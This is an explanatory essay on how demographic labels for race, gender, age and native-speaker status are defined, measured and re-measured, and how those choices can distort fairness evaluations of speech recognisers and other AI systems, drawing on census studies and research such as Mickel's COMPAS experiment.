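### Mickel's experiment with racial categories

Mickel tested how vague categories can affect a model. She trained six simple classifiers to predict whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend, using records from a dataset about COMPAS, a program that makes the same prediction. One classifier learned from the whole training set and one from Black and White defendants only. Two learned from White and Hispanic defendants, one with the group labelled "Other" and one without it. The last two learned from Black and Hispanic defendants, again one with "Other" and one without. None received race as an input.

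A developer could truthfully describe four of the six training sets as containing "White and non-White" defendants. The classifiers had similar overall accuracy, from 67.4% to 68.0%. Their false positive rates, the share of people who did not reoffend but were predicted to, varied much more. Among Black defendants, the rate was about 35% for the two "White and non-White" classifiers trained without data on Black defendants, and 40% to 41% for the two trained with it. Someone who knew only that the training data included "non-White" people could not have known which rate to expect.

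The results for smaller groups are less convincing. Accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 64.7% for Hispanic defendants and from 62.3% to 65.2% for "Other" defendants. Mickel's percentages are consistent with test groups of 102 and 69 people, so the best and worst classifiers would differ by only three correct predictions for Hispanic defendants and two for "Other" defendants. The experiment also changed which people the classifiers were trained on, so it doesn't show that relabeling the same people would change a model that never receives the labels.

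Different labels would change an evaluation's results, as Mickel's figures illustrate. The classifier trained on data from all groups had a false positive rate of 15.2% for White defendants, 22.8% for Hispanic defendants and 39.7% for Black defendants. With the same classifier and predictions, the gap between White and non-White defendants would be 7.6 percentage points if the "non-White" test group were entirely Hispanic and 24.5 points if it were entirely Black.

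Mickel proposes a documentation sheet, CIRCSheets, for people who create or use a dataset. Its questions cover which categories they used and why, who decided each person's category, and whether people could choose more than one. They also cover which country's ideas about race the categories reflect, how the categories treat groups such as Afro-Latinos, and what the developers know about the people they are classifying. When Mickel filled in a sheet for the COMPAS data, many of the answers were "unclear" or "unknown". It is unclear whether the defendants chose their own race or someone else chose it for them.

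She checked the questions with scholars of race and ethnicity but did not test whether evaluators who use the sheet draw better conclusions. She also warns that the sheet would be less useful if people treated it as one more checklist. Even so, anyone completing it for Fair-Speech would have had to explain why the dataset records exactly one ethnicity for each of its 593 people.

### Sex, gender and voice

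Most forms have a single question about gender, but at least three things could matter to an evaluator: sex registered at birth, gender identity (how people think of themselves), and the voice and appearance that a microphone and camera record. For most people all three match, so a question with two options works reasonably well for comparing men with women.

A transgender person's gender differs from the sex on their original birth certificate, so a gender label may not match their voice. At puberty, testosterone thickens the vocal folds and lowers the voice. Men speak at an average pitch of roughly 120 hertz and women at roughly 200. A trans woman who went through male puberty keeps the lower voice unless she trains it or has surgery, because oestrogen doesn't reverse the change. A trans man who takes testosterone usually develops a deeper voice within about a year. If both report their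 gender identity, her label may not match her pitch, and if both report the sex on their original birth certificates, his won't match.

This has little effect on the overall gap between men and women, because trans people are a small minority. If 0.5% of the speakers in Fair-Speech were trans, that would be three people. But it prevents anyone from measuring how well a recogniser works for trans people, since their recordings are included in the rows for men and women and nothing identifies them.

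*Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022), a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, recommends identifying transgender people with two questions. The first asks what sex the person was assigned at birth, on the original birth certificate, and offers "female" and "male". The second asks for the person's current gender and offers "female", "male", "transgender" and a space for a different term, with "Two-Spirit" as an additional option for Indigenous respondents. The researcher then compares the two answers. Someone who answers "male" and then "female" is counted as transgender, even if she wouldn't use that word for herself. The second question alone would not distinguish her from other women.

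The two-step question asks people to disclose something that could put them at risk if the data leaked, and a careless tick in either question can record someone who isn't trans as trans. To catch such mistakes, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey showed people their two answers and asked them to confirm. The National Academies advised researchers to ask about gender by default and to add sex at birth only when they have a reason to. Studying how speech recognisers handle trans voices is one such reason, but most chatbot evaluations don't need the extra question.

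### The 2021 census in England and Wales

In March 2021, the census in England and Wales instead asked everyone aged 16 or over a voluntary question: "Is the gender you identify with the same as your sex registered at birth?" People who answered "No" could write in their gender identity. Respondents had to compare their sex and gender themselves, whereas researchers make that comparison when they use the two-step question. The census wording is also hard to follow for anyone with limited English.

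The Office for National Statistics (ONS) published the results in January 2023. About 262,000 people, or 0.5% of those aged 16 or over, answered "No". Of these, 48,000 were trans men, 48,000 were trans women, 30,000 were non-binary and 18,000 gave another identity. The remaining 118,000 left the space blank.

Newham and Brent, two London boroughs with large immigrant populations, unexpectedly had the highest proportions, at about 1.5% and 1.3%. Brighton and Hove, which has one of the best-known LGBT communities in Britain, had about 1%. Michael Biggs, a sociologist at Oxford, found that people who spoke English poorly were counted as trans several times as often as people whose main language was English. In *Gender Identity in the 2021 Census of England and Wales* (2024), he argued that many of them had misunderstood the question. Someone who recognised "gender", "sex" and "birth" but missed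 the comparison might tick "No" to mean that nothing about them was unusual. Biggs concluded that the question was flawed and had produced spurious data.

The ONS replied that it had developed and tested the question over several years, and that the national total was broadly in line with other estimates. It accepted that some patterns in the data were consistent with people misreading the question, but said that they did not prove it. It added that trans people could also have been undercounted, because about 2.9 million people had left the question blank and some trans people may not have wanted to disclose their identity on a form that another member of the household might fill in or see. The ONS said it could not tell whether the total was too high or too low.

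In September 2024, at the ONS's request, the Office for Statistics Regulation removed the figures' status as accredited official statistics. They became "official statistics in development", a label for figures that are new or uncertain and need more caution.

The ONS's defence works best for the national total. Scotland's 2022 census asked people more directly whether they considered themselves trans or had a trans history, and 0.44% said yes, close to the ONS's 0.5%. But two errors that cancel out in a total can still distort a comparison between groups. The people who ticked "No" by mistake and the trans people who left the question blank differ in ways that could greatly affect a speech recogniser's accuracy.

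Suppose an evaluator puts the same question to 10,000 speakers. Thirty are trans and answer correctly. Another 20, all with limited English, tick "No" by mistake and are counted as trans. They are only one in 500 of all speakers, but two-fifths of the group recorded as trans. The recogniser gets 8% of words wrong for the trans speakers, the same as for most other people, but 20% for those with limited English. The evaluator will report an error rate of (30 × 8% + 20 × 20%) ÷ 50 = 12.8% for trans speakers, and may conclude that the recogniser is biased against them.

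### Age

Age is the easiest of the three labels to trust because it has a definite answer that a passport can confirm. But it reflects both how long people have lived and which generation they belong to. Their voices and faces change as they age, but they keep their generation's slang and habits of speech. A 70-year-old in a dataset from 2010 was born in 1940, and one in a dataset from 2026 was born in 1956. If a speech recogniser does better with the second, the reason may have more to do with vocabulary than with ageing voices.

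Most of the speech datasets ask for an age band rather than an exact age. Bands reveal less about each person, which helps to protect privacy, and they make it easier to fill each group, but they also hide any change that happens inside a band. Suppose a recogniser gets 6% of words wrong for everyone up to the age of 60, and the rate then rises by half a percentage point a year. In a band from 46 to 65, with the same number of speakers of each age, the average error rate is about 6.4%, even though the rate for 65-year-olds is 8.5%.

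An open-ended age band is even harder to interpret. The same recogniser will score 6% if a dataset's "56 or over" group consists of people aged 56 to 60, and 14.75% if it consists of people aged 75 to 80. Because the label is the same in both cases, a reader who didn't know the actual ages might think something had gone wrong with the recogniser.

Few age bands match the ages at which voices change. Fair-Speech divides speakers at 22, 30 and 45, when little happens to the voice. Even FairLENS's voice-based bands are approximate. Its youngest group runs up to 18, which puts boys of ten with men of 18, although boys' voices usually break between those ages. Later in life, women's pitch tends to fall around the menopause, while men's tends to rise in old age. No single age boundary suits both sexes, and averaging them together can make it seem that pitch hardly changes.

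Faces change fastest in childhood, when a photograph from two years ago may already be a poor match, and more slowly in adulthood. In its 2019 tests of face recognition programs, NIST found more false matches among children and old people than among the middle-aged. An evaluator testing a face recogniser would therefore want narrow age bands for children and perhaps a single wide one for people in their thirties and forties. The best bands for a speech recogniser would be different. Recording the year of birth, or age in whole years, lets each evaluator choose bands that suit the system being tested.

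### Should evaluators drop these categories?

Because the labels are such rough stand-ins, some people would rather not collect them, and the case is strongest for race and ethnicity. Kidane Gebremeskel and colleagues compare dividing genetic ancestry into categories to "slicing soup", because the variation is continuous and stays mixed wherever researchers divide it. Lu and colleagues warn that reporting results by race without defining race encourages people to believe the differences are biological. Medicine has a record of misusing race. Until 2021, a standard formula for kidney function included a correction for Black patients that made their kidneys look healthier than they were, so some received too little treatment.

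Another argument is that institutions should not, on principle, sort people by race at all. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), which proposes dropping the questions in 2030, says the count should be "colorblind" and calls race an immaterial personal characteristic. The Bureau also expects more people to complete a shorter form.

The argument for still collecting these labels is that a disparity doesn't go away when people stop recording it. Kidane Gebremeskel and colleagues have doubts about the categories, but they cite a study of health records in Scotland in which poor ethnicity data had hidden a 68% higher risk from COVID-19 among White Gypsies and Travellers. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warns that removing the census questions could encourage wider cuts to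 demographic data and leave health officials with less information. The same problem arises in AI evaluation, where, as Mickel notes, nobody can check whether a model works badly for MENA people as long as they are counted as White.

The kidney formula was harmful because it used race to calculate patients' results, whereas a disaggregated evaluation uses labels only to sort results. Critics are right that readers may still misinterpret those results. That risk is a reason to explain the categories, but it doesn't require abandoning them.

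With better measurements, evaluators would have less need for ethnicity labels, but would still need them for some questions. If an evaluator knew each speaker's dialect, ethnicity might add little to an explanation of why the recogniser fails. But a regulator or customer may want to know whether Black users get a worse service than White users, whatever the reason. The evaluator can't work that out from dialect scores without also knowing which users are Black.

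## What does "native speaker" measure?

People use "native speaker of English" to mean several things: someone whose first language was English, who learned it as a small child, who uses it more than any other language, who speaks it very well, whose accent listeners regard as native, or who considers themselves a native speaker. A question about native language still seems better suited to testing a speech recogniser than a question about ethnicity, because it is at least about language.

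A man who grew up in an English-speaking family in Ohio and never learned another language would be classified the same way under all six definitions. The classification often depends on the definition for people who speak several languages, or who grew up in countries where English is one of many languages.

### Four speakers, six definitions

Here are four hypothetical people with different language histories. A woman from Lagos has spoken English with her parents all her life. A man from Delhi spoke Hindi at home, started at an English-language school at four and now works in English. Another man moved from Mexico to Texas at four and now speaks Spanish only with his grandmother. A woman born in Chicago learned English from her father and Polish from her mother, both from birth.

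| Is this person a native speaker of English, judging by... | Lagos | Delhi | Mexico, then Texas | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First language learned? | Yes | No | No | Yes, along with Polish |
| Learning before the age of five? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language used most? | Yes | At work, but not at home | Yes | Yes |
| Proficiency? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accent, to most American listeners? | Probably not | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
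| Their own opinion? | Could go either way | Could go either way | Probably | Yes |

An evaluator who asks about first language will group the woman from Lagos with the man from Ohio, and the man from Texas with someone who started learning English at 30. A speech recogniser trained mainly on American speech would probably make fewer errors on the man from Texas than on the woman from Lagos, although he would be labelled the non-native speaker.

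A native accent is no easier to define, because whether someone sounds native depends on who is listening. *The Notion of the Native Speaker Put to the Test* (Vulchanova, Vulchanov and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with native speakers of Austrian German who had lived for a long time in an English-speaking country. Austrians who spoke only German rated them as less native-sounding than Austrians who also spoke English did.

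Researchers disagree about the definition too. Cheng, Burgess and colleagues (2021), in *The Problematic Concept of Native Speaker in Psycholinguistics*, sort the definitions they found into three kinds, based on a person's history, proficiency or identity. One study of Swedish counted people as native speakers only if they had spoken only Swedish at home as children, gone to school only in Swedish, and always lived where most people spoke it. The same rule for English would exclude all four people in the table. By contrast, young members of the Dene Tha community in Alberta consider themselves native speakers of their heritage language even if they don't speak it fluently.

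### Two definitions in Fair-Speech

The Fair-Speech paper uses two of these definitions for what appears to be one label. In the abstract, Veliche and colleagues list whether participants "consider themselves native English speakers" among the details collected, but their table of speakers divides participants by first language, into "L1" (English) and "L2" (any other). The introduction mentions both, so participants may have answered two questions. Veliche and colleagues don't explain how they classified anyone whose answers conflicted, such as the man who moved to Texas at four.

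The choice between grouping people by first language and by whether they consider themselves native speakers could change the result considerably. Suppose 40 of the 111 people in the L2 group moved to the United States as small children and consider themselves native speakers. A recogniser gets 5% of words wrong for them and for the 482 people in the L1 group, but 12% for the other 71. If everyone says the same number of words, grouping by first language gives the L2 group an error rate of (40 × 5% + 71 × 12%) ÷ 111 = 9.5%, which is 4.5 percentage points above the L1 group's. Grouping by whether people consider themselves native speakers gives a gap of 7 points. In the real data, the L1 group had the higher error rate with Whisper large-v2, so evaluators can't even assume they know which group will have more errors.

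Fair-Speech includes the first language of each person in the L2 group, most often Spanish or Mandarin. An evaluator can therefore analyse these speakers by first language, but can't tell from this label whether someone learned English at four or at 30.

### The case against the term

The practical objection to "native speaker" is that participants and researchers may understand it differently. Cheng, Burgess and colleagues describe a man who grew up in Pakistan and spent his first 35 years in places where Hindi-Urdu was dominant. He had gone to school in Hindi-Urdu and English, and he gave himself the highest rating for comfort in speaking, understanding, reading and writing Hindi-Urdu. Yet when the researchers asked whether he was a native speaker of Hindi-Urdu, he said no, and he said the same for English. A study that recruited only self-described native speakers would have excluded him.

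Others gave the same answer. Cheng, Kramer and colleagues (2022), in *Moving past indirect proxies for language experience*, asked a sample of Hindi-Urdu speakers the same two questions, and eight considered themselves native speakers of neither language. The questionnaires from these eight showed no other language that could have been their native one.

One possible reason is that multilingual people tend to underrate their abilities when others look down on the way their community speaks. Race matters too. Cheng, Burgess and colleagues cite experiments in which listeners rated recordings as more native or less accented when they saw a white face while listening. People whom strangers have long treated as foreigners may hesitate to tick "native speaker", even if English is their only language.

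Translation adds another difficulty for evaluators working in several countries. The usual Russian phrase for "native language" evokes family and homeland, and Soviet policy tied languages to national territories. A Kyrgyz woman who learned Russian in early childhood and speaks it most of the time may therefore name Kyrgyz as her native language.

Some linguists want to abandon the category "native speaker". Birkeland, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting nativeness to produce a more accurate and just Linguistics*, argue that it is a cluster of beliefs about language and that researchers should not treat it as an objective category. Namboodiripad, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Finding our ROLE*, add that such labels lack empirical validity and reinforce social inequities. Several researchers contributed to both papers, so the papers are not independent assessments.

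### The case for keeping it

The linguist Davies, in *The Native Speaker in Applied Linguistics*, accepts that much of what people believe about native speakers is myth, but thinks the term still describes something real. Davies distinguishes native speakers from very good learners by whether they learned the language in childhood, because tests of grammar or fluency can't conclusively tell the two groups apart. Davies also thinks that a child can have more than one native language, and that people who start learning a language after puberty very rarely become native speakers of it. By this rule, all four people in the table are native speakers of English, whereas the Swedish rule excluded them all.

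There is evidence that early experience has lasting effects. *On the Reliability of the Notion of Native Signer and Its Risks* compares deaf people who were first exposed to a sign language at birth, between the ages of one and five, or between six and 15. Exposure from birth was important for competence in sentence structure, beyond the benefit of starting early. The groups were small, with fewer than 15 people per group in each of three sign languages, and the effect varied between tests. Deaf children who start late may also have had little access to any language before then, which is rarely true of hearing children who learn English as a second language.

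Vulchanova and colleagues describe a compromise in which people are more or less typical native speakers depending on their competence, education and early surroundings. This fits the evidence better than a yes-or-no category, but an evaluator who adopts it has to measure each of those things and can't get much use from a single tick box.

The strongest practical argument for the term is that people often get the same label whichever definition is used. This is true of almost everyone in a study of 500 Americans who speak only English and 100 people who started learning it as adults. The label becomes unreliable when the sample includes many people who moved as children, grew up bilingual or speak varieties such as Nigerian or Indian English. Davies concedes that a division based on biography hides people who are bilingual or who have moved. Evaluators can also ask about biography directly,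 so his argument better supports asking when people learned English than asking whether they are native speakers.

### How well do people rate their own proficiency?

Asking people how well they speak a language avoids the word "native" in principle. In *When a seven is not a seven*, Tomoschuk, Ferreira and Gollan (2018) compared such ratings with test scores from bilingual students at the University of California, San Diego. The students rated their speaking from 1 ("almost none") to 7 ("like a native speaker"), so the top of the scale still used the term. They also named 68 pictures in each of their languages.

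The same rating meant different things in different groups. Among 992 Spanish–English and 223 Chinese–English bilinguals, the average scores in Spanish or Chinese were:

| Self-rating out of 7 | Spanish–English bilinguals, Spanish score out of 68 | Chinese–English bilinguals, Chinese score out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42.1 | 30.1 |
| 7 | 50.9 | 59.0 |

Tomoschuk and colleagues checked whether the pictures were easier to name in one language than in the other by reanalysing data from 114 bilinguals whom trained interviewers had also rated. The relationship between the interviewers' ratings and the picture scores did not differ significantly between the two groups, which suggests that the students' own ratings were the problem. People may judge themselves against different people, such as their classmates or their grandparents.

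Students were also poor at comparing their skills in their two languages. Of the Spanish–English bilinguals who rated themselves equally good at both, 59.2% named at least 10% more pictures in one language than in the other.

Self-ratings are still informative. Together with the pair of languages a student spoke, they accounted for 39% of the variation in English scores and 30% of the variation in Spanish or Chinese scores. The two groups' English scores were also close at the top of the scale. Among older Spanish–English bilinguals, *Predicting naming scores from language history* found that self-rated proficiency predicted naming scores better than self-reported language use did. Picture naming is itself an incomplete test because it measures vocabulary but not grammar or accent. A self-rating can separate beginners from fluent speakers, but a 7 from one community may not equal a 7 from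 another.

### Text systems and raters

Text carries no accent, so for a text system the label has to stand for something else. The woman from Lagos may write English that nobody in Ohio would find unusual, even though a speech recogniser mistranscribes her speech. The man from Delhi might ask a chatbot to "prepone" a meeting, a common Indian English word for moving something earlier. If the chatbot misunderstands him, the cause is his variety of English, not a lack of proficiency. The same chatbot may misunderstand someone who started learning English last year because of their grammatical mistakes. Grouping these two people as "non-native" would combine two problems that need different solutions.

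Evaluators also use the label to choose raters, usually because they want people who will understand the text, but it is an imperfect guide to comprehension. Vulchanova and colleagues review research finding that adult native speakers of English vary, partly with education, in how well they understand passive sentences. A first-language filter may also exclude the man from Delhi, who reads English all day at work. A short comprehension test, like the one in the SCOOTER study of altered images, checks the relevant ability directly.

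The task matters as well. When raters judge whether a chatbot's English sounds natural, many people in Delhi will accept "prepone" and many in Ohio will think it is wrong. An evaluator who recruits "native speakers" without specifying a variety of English has not decided which judgment to treat as correct.

The experiment by Cheng, Kramer and colleagues used a task similar to a rater's. They asked 65 Hindi-Urdu speakers to rate how acceptable sentences sounded, from 1 to 7, and then tested which facts about the speakers best predicted their ratings of 20 grammatical and 19 ungrammatical sentences. The best predictor was how comfortable people said they were with the language. Whether they considered themselves native speakers and where they had lived were both reliably worse predictors, and how much they currently used the language was the worst. A second comparison, about word order, was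 inconclusive.

The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through their own contacts, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere. But comfort was also self-reported, and people could give useful information about themselves when the question was specific enough.

### More exact questions

Researchers who study bilingualism often use a language history questionnaire, which asks separately about when, where and how people learned and use each language. One of the most common is the Language Experience and Proficiency Questionnaire, which Marian, Blumenfeld and Kaushanskaya published in 2007. Tomoschuk and colleagues complain that many studies cite it to justify relying on self-ratings but leave out the language history and use it also covers.

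Evaluators rarely need a whole questionnaire. Cheng, Burgess and colleagues list questions for each aspect of language experience, and a few of them, adapted to English, would cover most evaluations:

| Question | Where it would help |
|---|---|
| At what age did you begin learning English? | Speech, because late learners tend to have stronger accents |
| Where have you lived, at what ages, and which languages did you speak there? | Speech, to separate accents from Lagos, Delhi and Texas |
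| What percentage of the time do you speak English at home, at work and with friends? | Speech and conversation |
| How comfortable are you reading and writing English, from 1 to 7? | Text systems and raters |
| Do you consider yourself a native speaker of English? | Studies of how people see themselves |

Ages and percentages also let an evaluator check whether errors increase steadily with the age at which people learned the language, instead of dividing everyone into two groups. But a list of places and dates can identify a person much more easily than a ticked box can, so a public dataset might have to release only the country where someone spent most of their childhood.

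When a dataset lacks these answers, where people come from is not a reliable substitute. *CS-Dialogue* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes 104 hours of recorded conversation in which 200 Chinese speakers switched between Mandarin and English. The speakers came from 30 regions, including 52 people from Sichuan and 17 from Guangdong. The paper states that these regions should not be interpreted as labels for native language, dialect or variety of English. Someone from Guangdong, for example, may have grown up speaking Cantonese, Hakka, Teochew or Mandarin.

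The researchers required evidence of English proficiency, such as a test score, and auditioned every speaker. But they did not systematically keep individual scores or information about home languages and dialects, so nobody can use those details to explain why a speech recogniser does worse on some speakers. The paper also describes the participants' English pronunciation as typical of native Mandarin speakers, an assumption about their native language that the researchers could have tested with the missing records.

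## Would the same person give the same answer again?

Someone with an Indian mother and a Scottish father might tick "Mixed" on one form and "Indian" on the next, and be sincere both times. An evaluator who asks each participant only once cannot detect such a change. Most of the evidence on how often people's answers change comes from national censuses, where researchers measure it in two ways.

In a repeat interview, researchers ask the same people the same question again, usually within months. With linked records, they match each person's entries in two existing datasets, such as censuses ten years apart. Linked records cover far more people, but the form or the person may have changed in the meantime. Repeat interviews avoid most of that problem, but they depend on people agreeing to take part. When the ONS checked answers to the 2021 census in England and Wales by telephone, only 7.9%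 of the households it selected took part.

### Why 96% agreement can mislead

Suppose 1,000 people answer the same question twice. The first time, 100 choose group A and 900 choose group B. The second time, 20 people switch from A to B and another 20 switch from B to A. The other 960 repeat their answer, so agreement is 96%. But only 80 of the 100 people in group A gave the same answer again, compared with 880 of the 900 in group B (97.8%). Both groups are the same size as before, so someone who saw only the totals could not tell that anyone had switched.

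Cohen's kappa is a measure that allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect if people's second answers were unrelated to their first but the groups stayed the same size. Here it is 10% × 10% + 90% × 90% = 82%, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.78. A kappa of 1 means everyone repeated their answer, and 0 means agreement was no better than chance. If the two groups had 500 people each and the same number switched, agreement would still be 96%, but kappa would be 0.92.

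The problem is worst for very small groups. In its 2021 telephone survey, the ONS repeated the census question about whether people's gender was the same as their sex registered at birth, and 99.5% of answers agreed. But only about 0.5% of people had answered "No" in the census. If all of them had said "Yes" on the telephone, agreement would still have been about 99.5%, and kappa would have been zero. Kappa is a single figure for the whole sample, so evaluators also need the repeat rate for each group.

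### Ethnicity in England and Wales

Simpson, Jivraj and Warren (2016), in *The stability of ethnic identity in England and Wales 2001–2011*, used a study that links the census records of everyone born on any of four dates in the year, about 1% of the population. Of the 419,455 people they found in both the 2001 and 2011 censuses, 96.0% had the same ethnic group both times, or its nearest equivalent.

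| Ethnic group in 2001 | People | Same label in 2011 | Change in group's size from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| White British | 370,669 | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| Bangladeshi | 2,649 | 96.5% | +5.0% |
| Indian | 10,262 | 88.0% | −4.2% |
| Black African | 2,866 | 83.1% | −5.0% |
| Black Caribbean | 3,611 | 81.1% | −3.0% |
| White Irish | 4,102 | 73.8% | −7.7% |
| White and Asian | 1,491 | 58.8% | −0.3% |
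| White and Black African | 584 | 56.8% | −11.0% |
| Other Mixed | 1,109 | 29.6% | +9.3% |
| Any other ethnic group | 1,427 | 12.1% | −0.7% |

White British people made up 88% of the sample, so the overall figure mostly describes them. Among everyone else, only about 75% kept their label. The White and Asian group was almost exactly the same size in both years, although two-fifths of its original members had left and a similar number had joined.

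Merging categories removes only some of the inconsistency. When all the Mixed categories are combined into one, 68.6% of the people in that category in 2001 were still in it in 2011. Most of the others had moved to a single-group category, often White British.

In some groups, birthplace made a large difference to whether people kept the same label. Of the people recorded as White Irish in 2001, 90% of those born in Ireland had the same label ten years later, but only 46% of those born in the UK did. An evaluator studying Irish accents would probably find the people born in Ireland more useful anyway.

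### Why the labels changed

Simpson and colleagues estimated how much each cause contributed to the changes:

| Cause | Share of changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More than one answer fits | 38–53% | A British citizen of Turkish origin could choose "White British", "Other White" or "Other" |
| The census office filled in a missing answer | 19% | It copied the answer from a similar household nearby |
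| The question changed | 10–15% | "Arab" became an option in 2011 |
| Somebody else filled in the form | 10–15% | A father answered for his daughter in 2001, and she answered for herself in 2011 |
| The person's identity changed | 5–10% | Someone came to feel more British than Irish |
| Processing errors | 2.6% | A scanner misread a tick |
| Written answers went into a different category | 0.5% | "Kashmiri" counted as Pakistani in 2001 but not in 2011 |

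The layout of a form can affect people's answers. In 2001, the boxes for "British" and "Irish" were side by side in one row, and some British people may have ticked the wrong one. Just over half of the people who changed their answer from White Irish in 2001 to White British in 2011 were born outside Ireland and Northern Ireland and, in 2011, described their national identity only as English, Scottish, Welsh or British. Many of them may never have meant to call themselves Irish.

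Adding new categories to the form matters even more. Between the 1991 and 2001 censuses, 23% of both the Caribbean and the African group switched category, a figure noted by Kidane Gebremeskel and colleagues, who call self-report an unstable foundation for research. But the 2001 form was the first to offer Mixed categories, and Simpson and colleagues think this probably caused some of the switching. Over the next decade, when those categories stayed the same, the figure fell to 19% for the Caribbean group and 17% for the African group.

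The census office's guesses at missing answers were much less accurate for small groups. Simpson and colleagues looked at people who gave their ethnic group in 2001 but left the question blank in 2011. The guess matched the earlier answer for 96.7% of White British people, 54.2% of Indian people and 8.2% of people in the Mixed groups. An evaluator who fills in missing labels by copying them from similar participants should expect the same pattern.

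The largest share in the table is the least certain, because Simpson and colleagues did not measure it. They calculated it by subtracting the shares for the other causes, and at least one of those looks too small. The 2.6% for processing errors is the sum of two error rates, 1.4% in 2001 and 1.2% in 2011, which the ONS found by checking a sample of census answers by hand. These rates appear to be shares of answers, but the table's figures should be shares of changes. If processing gave 2.6% of people a wrong label, that alone would explain about two-thirds of the 4% who changed.

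Even so, repeat interviews suggest that many people find that more than one answer fits. Two to five months after the 2011 census, interviewers visited a sample of households and asked the census questions again. Among adults who answered for themselves, 5.3% gave a different ethnic group from the one on their census form. The question was the same both times, but only the census answers had gone through the scanner.

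The rate of changed answers over a few months was also no lower than the rate over ten years. If people were gradually changing their identities, far more should have switched in a decade than in a few months. Simpson and colleagues therefore concluded that lasting changes of identity were rare. But people filled in the census form themselves and gave their second answer to an interviewer, and twice as many answered Mixed the second time. Talking to someone may have prompted fuller answers, which would inflate the short-term rate and make lasting changes look rarer than they are.

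People can give different answers at different times when several answers are equally true, as with national identity. The ONS asked people in 2021 whether they were English, Welsh, Scottish, Northern Irish, British or something else, and let them choose as many as they liked. Only 59.2% gave the same answer three to five months later. Three-quarters of the mismatches were between "English" alone, "British" alone and both together. When the ONS counted all the UK identities as one, agreement rose to 93.1%.

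### Race and Hispanic origin in the United States

Liebler, Rastogi and colleagues (2014), in *America's Churning Races*, linked the 2000 and 2010 census records of about 162 million people. Around 9.8 million of them had a different response for race or Hispanic origin in 2010, which Lu and colleagues give as 6.1%. The linked records are not representative of the population. One person also often answers for the household, so some of these changes may only mean that a different household member filled in the form.

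As in England and Wales, the rate varied widely between groups. Liebler and colleagues found that labels were relatively stable for non-Hispanic people who chose only White, Black or Asian, but changed much more often for American Indians, Pacific Islanders and people who chose several races. Lu and colleagues found that only 10% of non-Hispanic people who reported being both American Indian and Pacific Islander in 2000 chose the same two categories in 2010. Hispanic people were consistent about being Hispanic but often changed their race, which is unsurprising given how many did not recognise themselves in any of the races on the form.

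The short-term evidence is similar. Liebler and colleagues cite the Census Bureau's repeat interviews soon after each census, in which 4% of people gave a different race in 1990, 8% in 2000 and 6% in 2010. In another survey later in 2000, 97% to 98% of White, Black and Asian respondents repeated their census answer, but only about 40% of people who had chosen several races in the census did so again. Letting participants tick more than one box records mixed backgrounds that a single choice would hide, but it doesn't make the answers consistent.

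Where people are asked can affect their answer as much as when they are asked. In a national study of American adolescents in the mid-1990s, 12% gave a different race at home from the one they gave at school.

Chen and Li (2025), in *Changing self-identification among immigrants in the United States*, used a less direct method. They counted how many people who had moved to the United States between 1960 and 1999 were in each of 46 racial categories in annual surveys from 2000 to 2021. Nobody new can join the group who arrived in the 1980s, for example, so it should only shrink as members die or leave the country. If a category grows within that group, people must have moved into it from other categories.

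The number of people who chose "White" and also wrote in another race grew the most, by an average of about 20,800 a year. The number who chose only "White" fell by about 63,200 a year, partly because of deaths and emigration.

Chen and Li did not follow individuals, so they could not see who switched or how often. They also treated the survey's race question as consistent throughout, but in 2020 the Census Bureau added space to write in origins under "White" and "Black", and began coding more of what people wrote. A woman who ticked "White" every year and used the new space to write "Brazilian" could have moved into the growing category without changing how she saw herself. The study is good evidence that immigrants' recorded labels change, but weaker evidence that their identities do.

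### Gender and age

People repeat their gender much more consistently than their ethnicity. In the 2021 telephone survey, the ONS found 99.3% agreement on sex.

Evidence from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small online tasks, is similar. *Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers Can Provide Consistent and Economically Meaningful Data* (Johnson and Ryan, 2018) compared answers from workers who happened to take part in more than one of 11 experiments between 2012 and 2018. Of the 678 who gave their gender at least twice, 666 (98.2%) gave the same answer the first and last time, on average 401 days apart. Eight changed from male to female and four from female to male. Kappa is also high, at about 0.96, because neither men nor women were a small group.

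Some of the 12 may have changed gender between experiments. One worker answered "male" once and then "female" in two later experiments, which looks more like a transition, or a mistake the first time, than careless clicking. A transition matters when testing a speech recogniser because the person's voice may have changed as well.

Age is the one label that should change, and by a known amount. Johnson and Ryan had two or more reported ages for 418 workers, on average 289 days apart. Eight workers reported a younger age later, and five reported an impossibly large increase, including one of 17 years in 163 days. The other 97% gave plausible answers. The correlation between first and last ages was 0.977, but this doesn't show that the ages were accurate, because it would have been just as high if every worker had taken five years off their age both times.

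Consistent answers don't prove honesty, because a person can give the same false answer twice. The workers who took part more than once were also older and more likely to be men than those who took part only once, so they were not typical of everyone on the site.

### Using labels again

An evaluator who has asked only once can estimate reliability by asking some participants again a few weeks later, with the same wording and on the same kind of device. A precise estimate needs enough people from each group. If 40 of 50 people in a group repeat their answer, the rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 69% to 91%. The smallest ethnic groups in Fair-Speech have fewer than 25 speakers each, so even asking all of them again would give only a rough estimate.

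When people change their answer, keeping both answers lets the evaluator calculate the results with each and see whether they differ. Treating these people as careless and removing them would, on the census evidence, exclude people of mixed background far more often than anyone else, and leave groups of people who fit the categories unusually well.

Stored answers go out of date faster for some labels than for others. Age bands do so at a predictable rate. A band from 23 to 30 covers eight years, so if its members are spread evenly, one in eight will leave it each year. Storing the date of birth instead avoids this. For ethnicity, the census evidence suggests that an answer from five years ago may match a new one only slightly less often than an answer from a few months ago, provided the question was the same.

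The profile and the evaluator's own survey often offer different options, so people aren't answering the same question. Simpson and colleagues describe a comparison of the 2011 census with school records from January of that year for 6.7 million children in England. The recorded ethnic group differed for 13% of the children, even after researchers had matched the categories. An evaluator who takes some participants' labels from profiles and others' from a new form may therefore find differences between the two sets of participants that come only from the forms.

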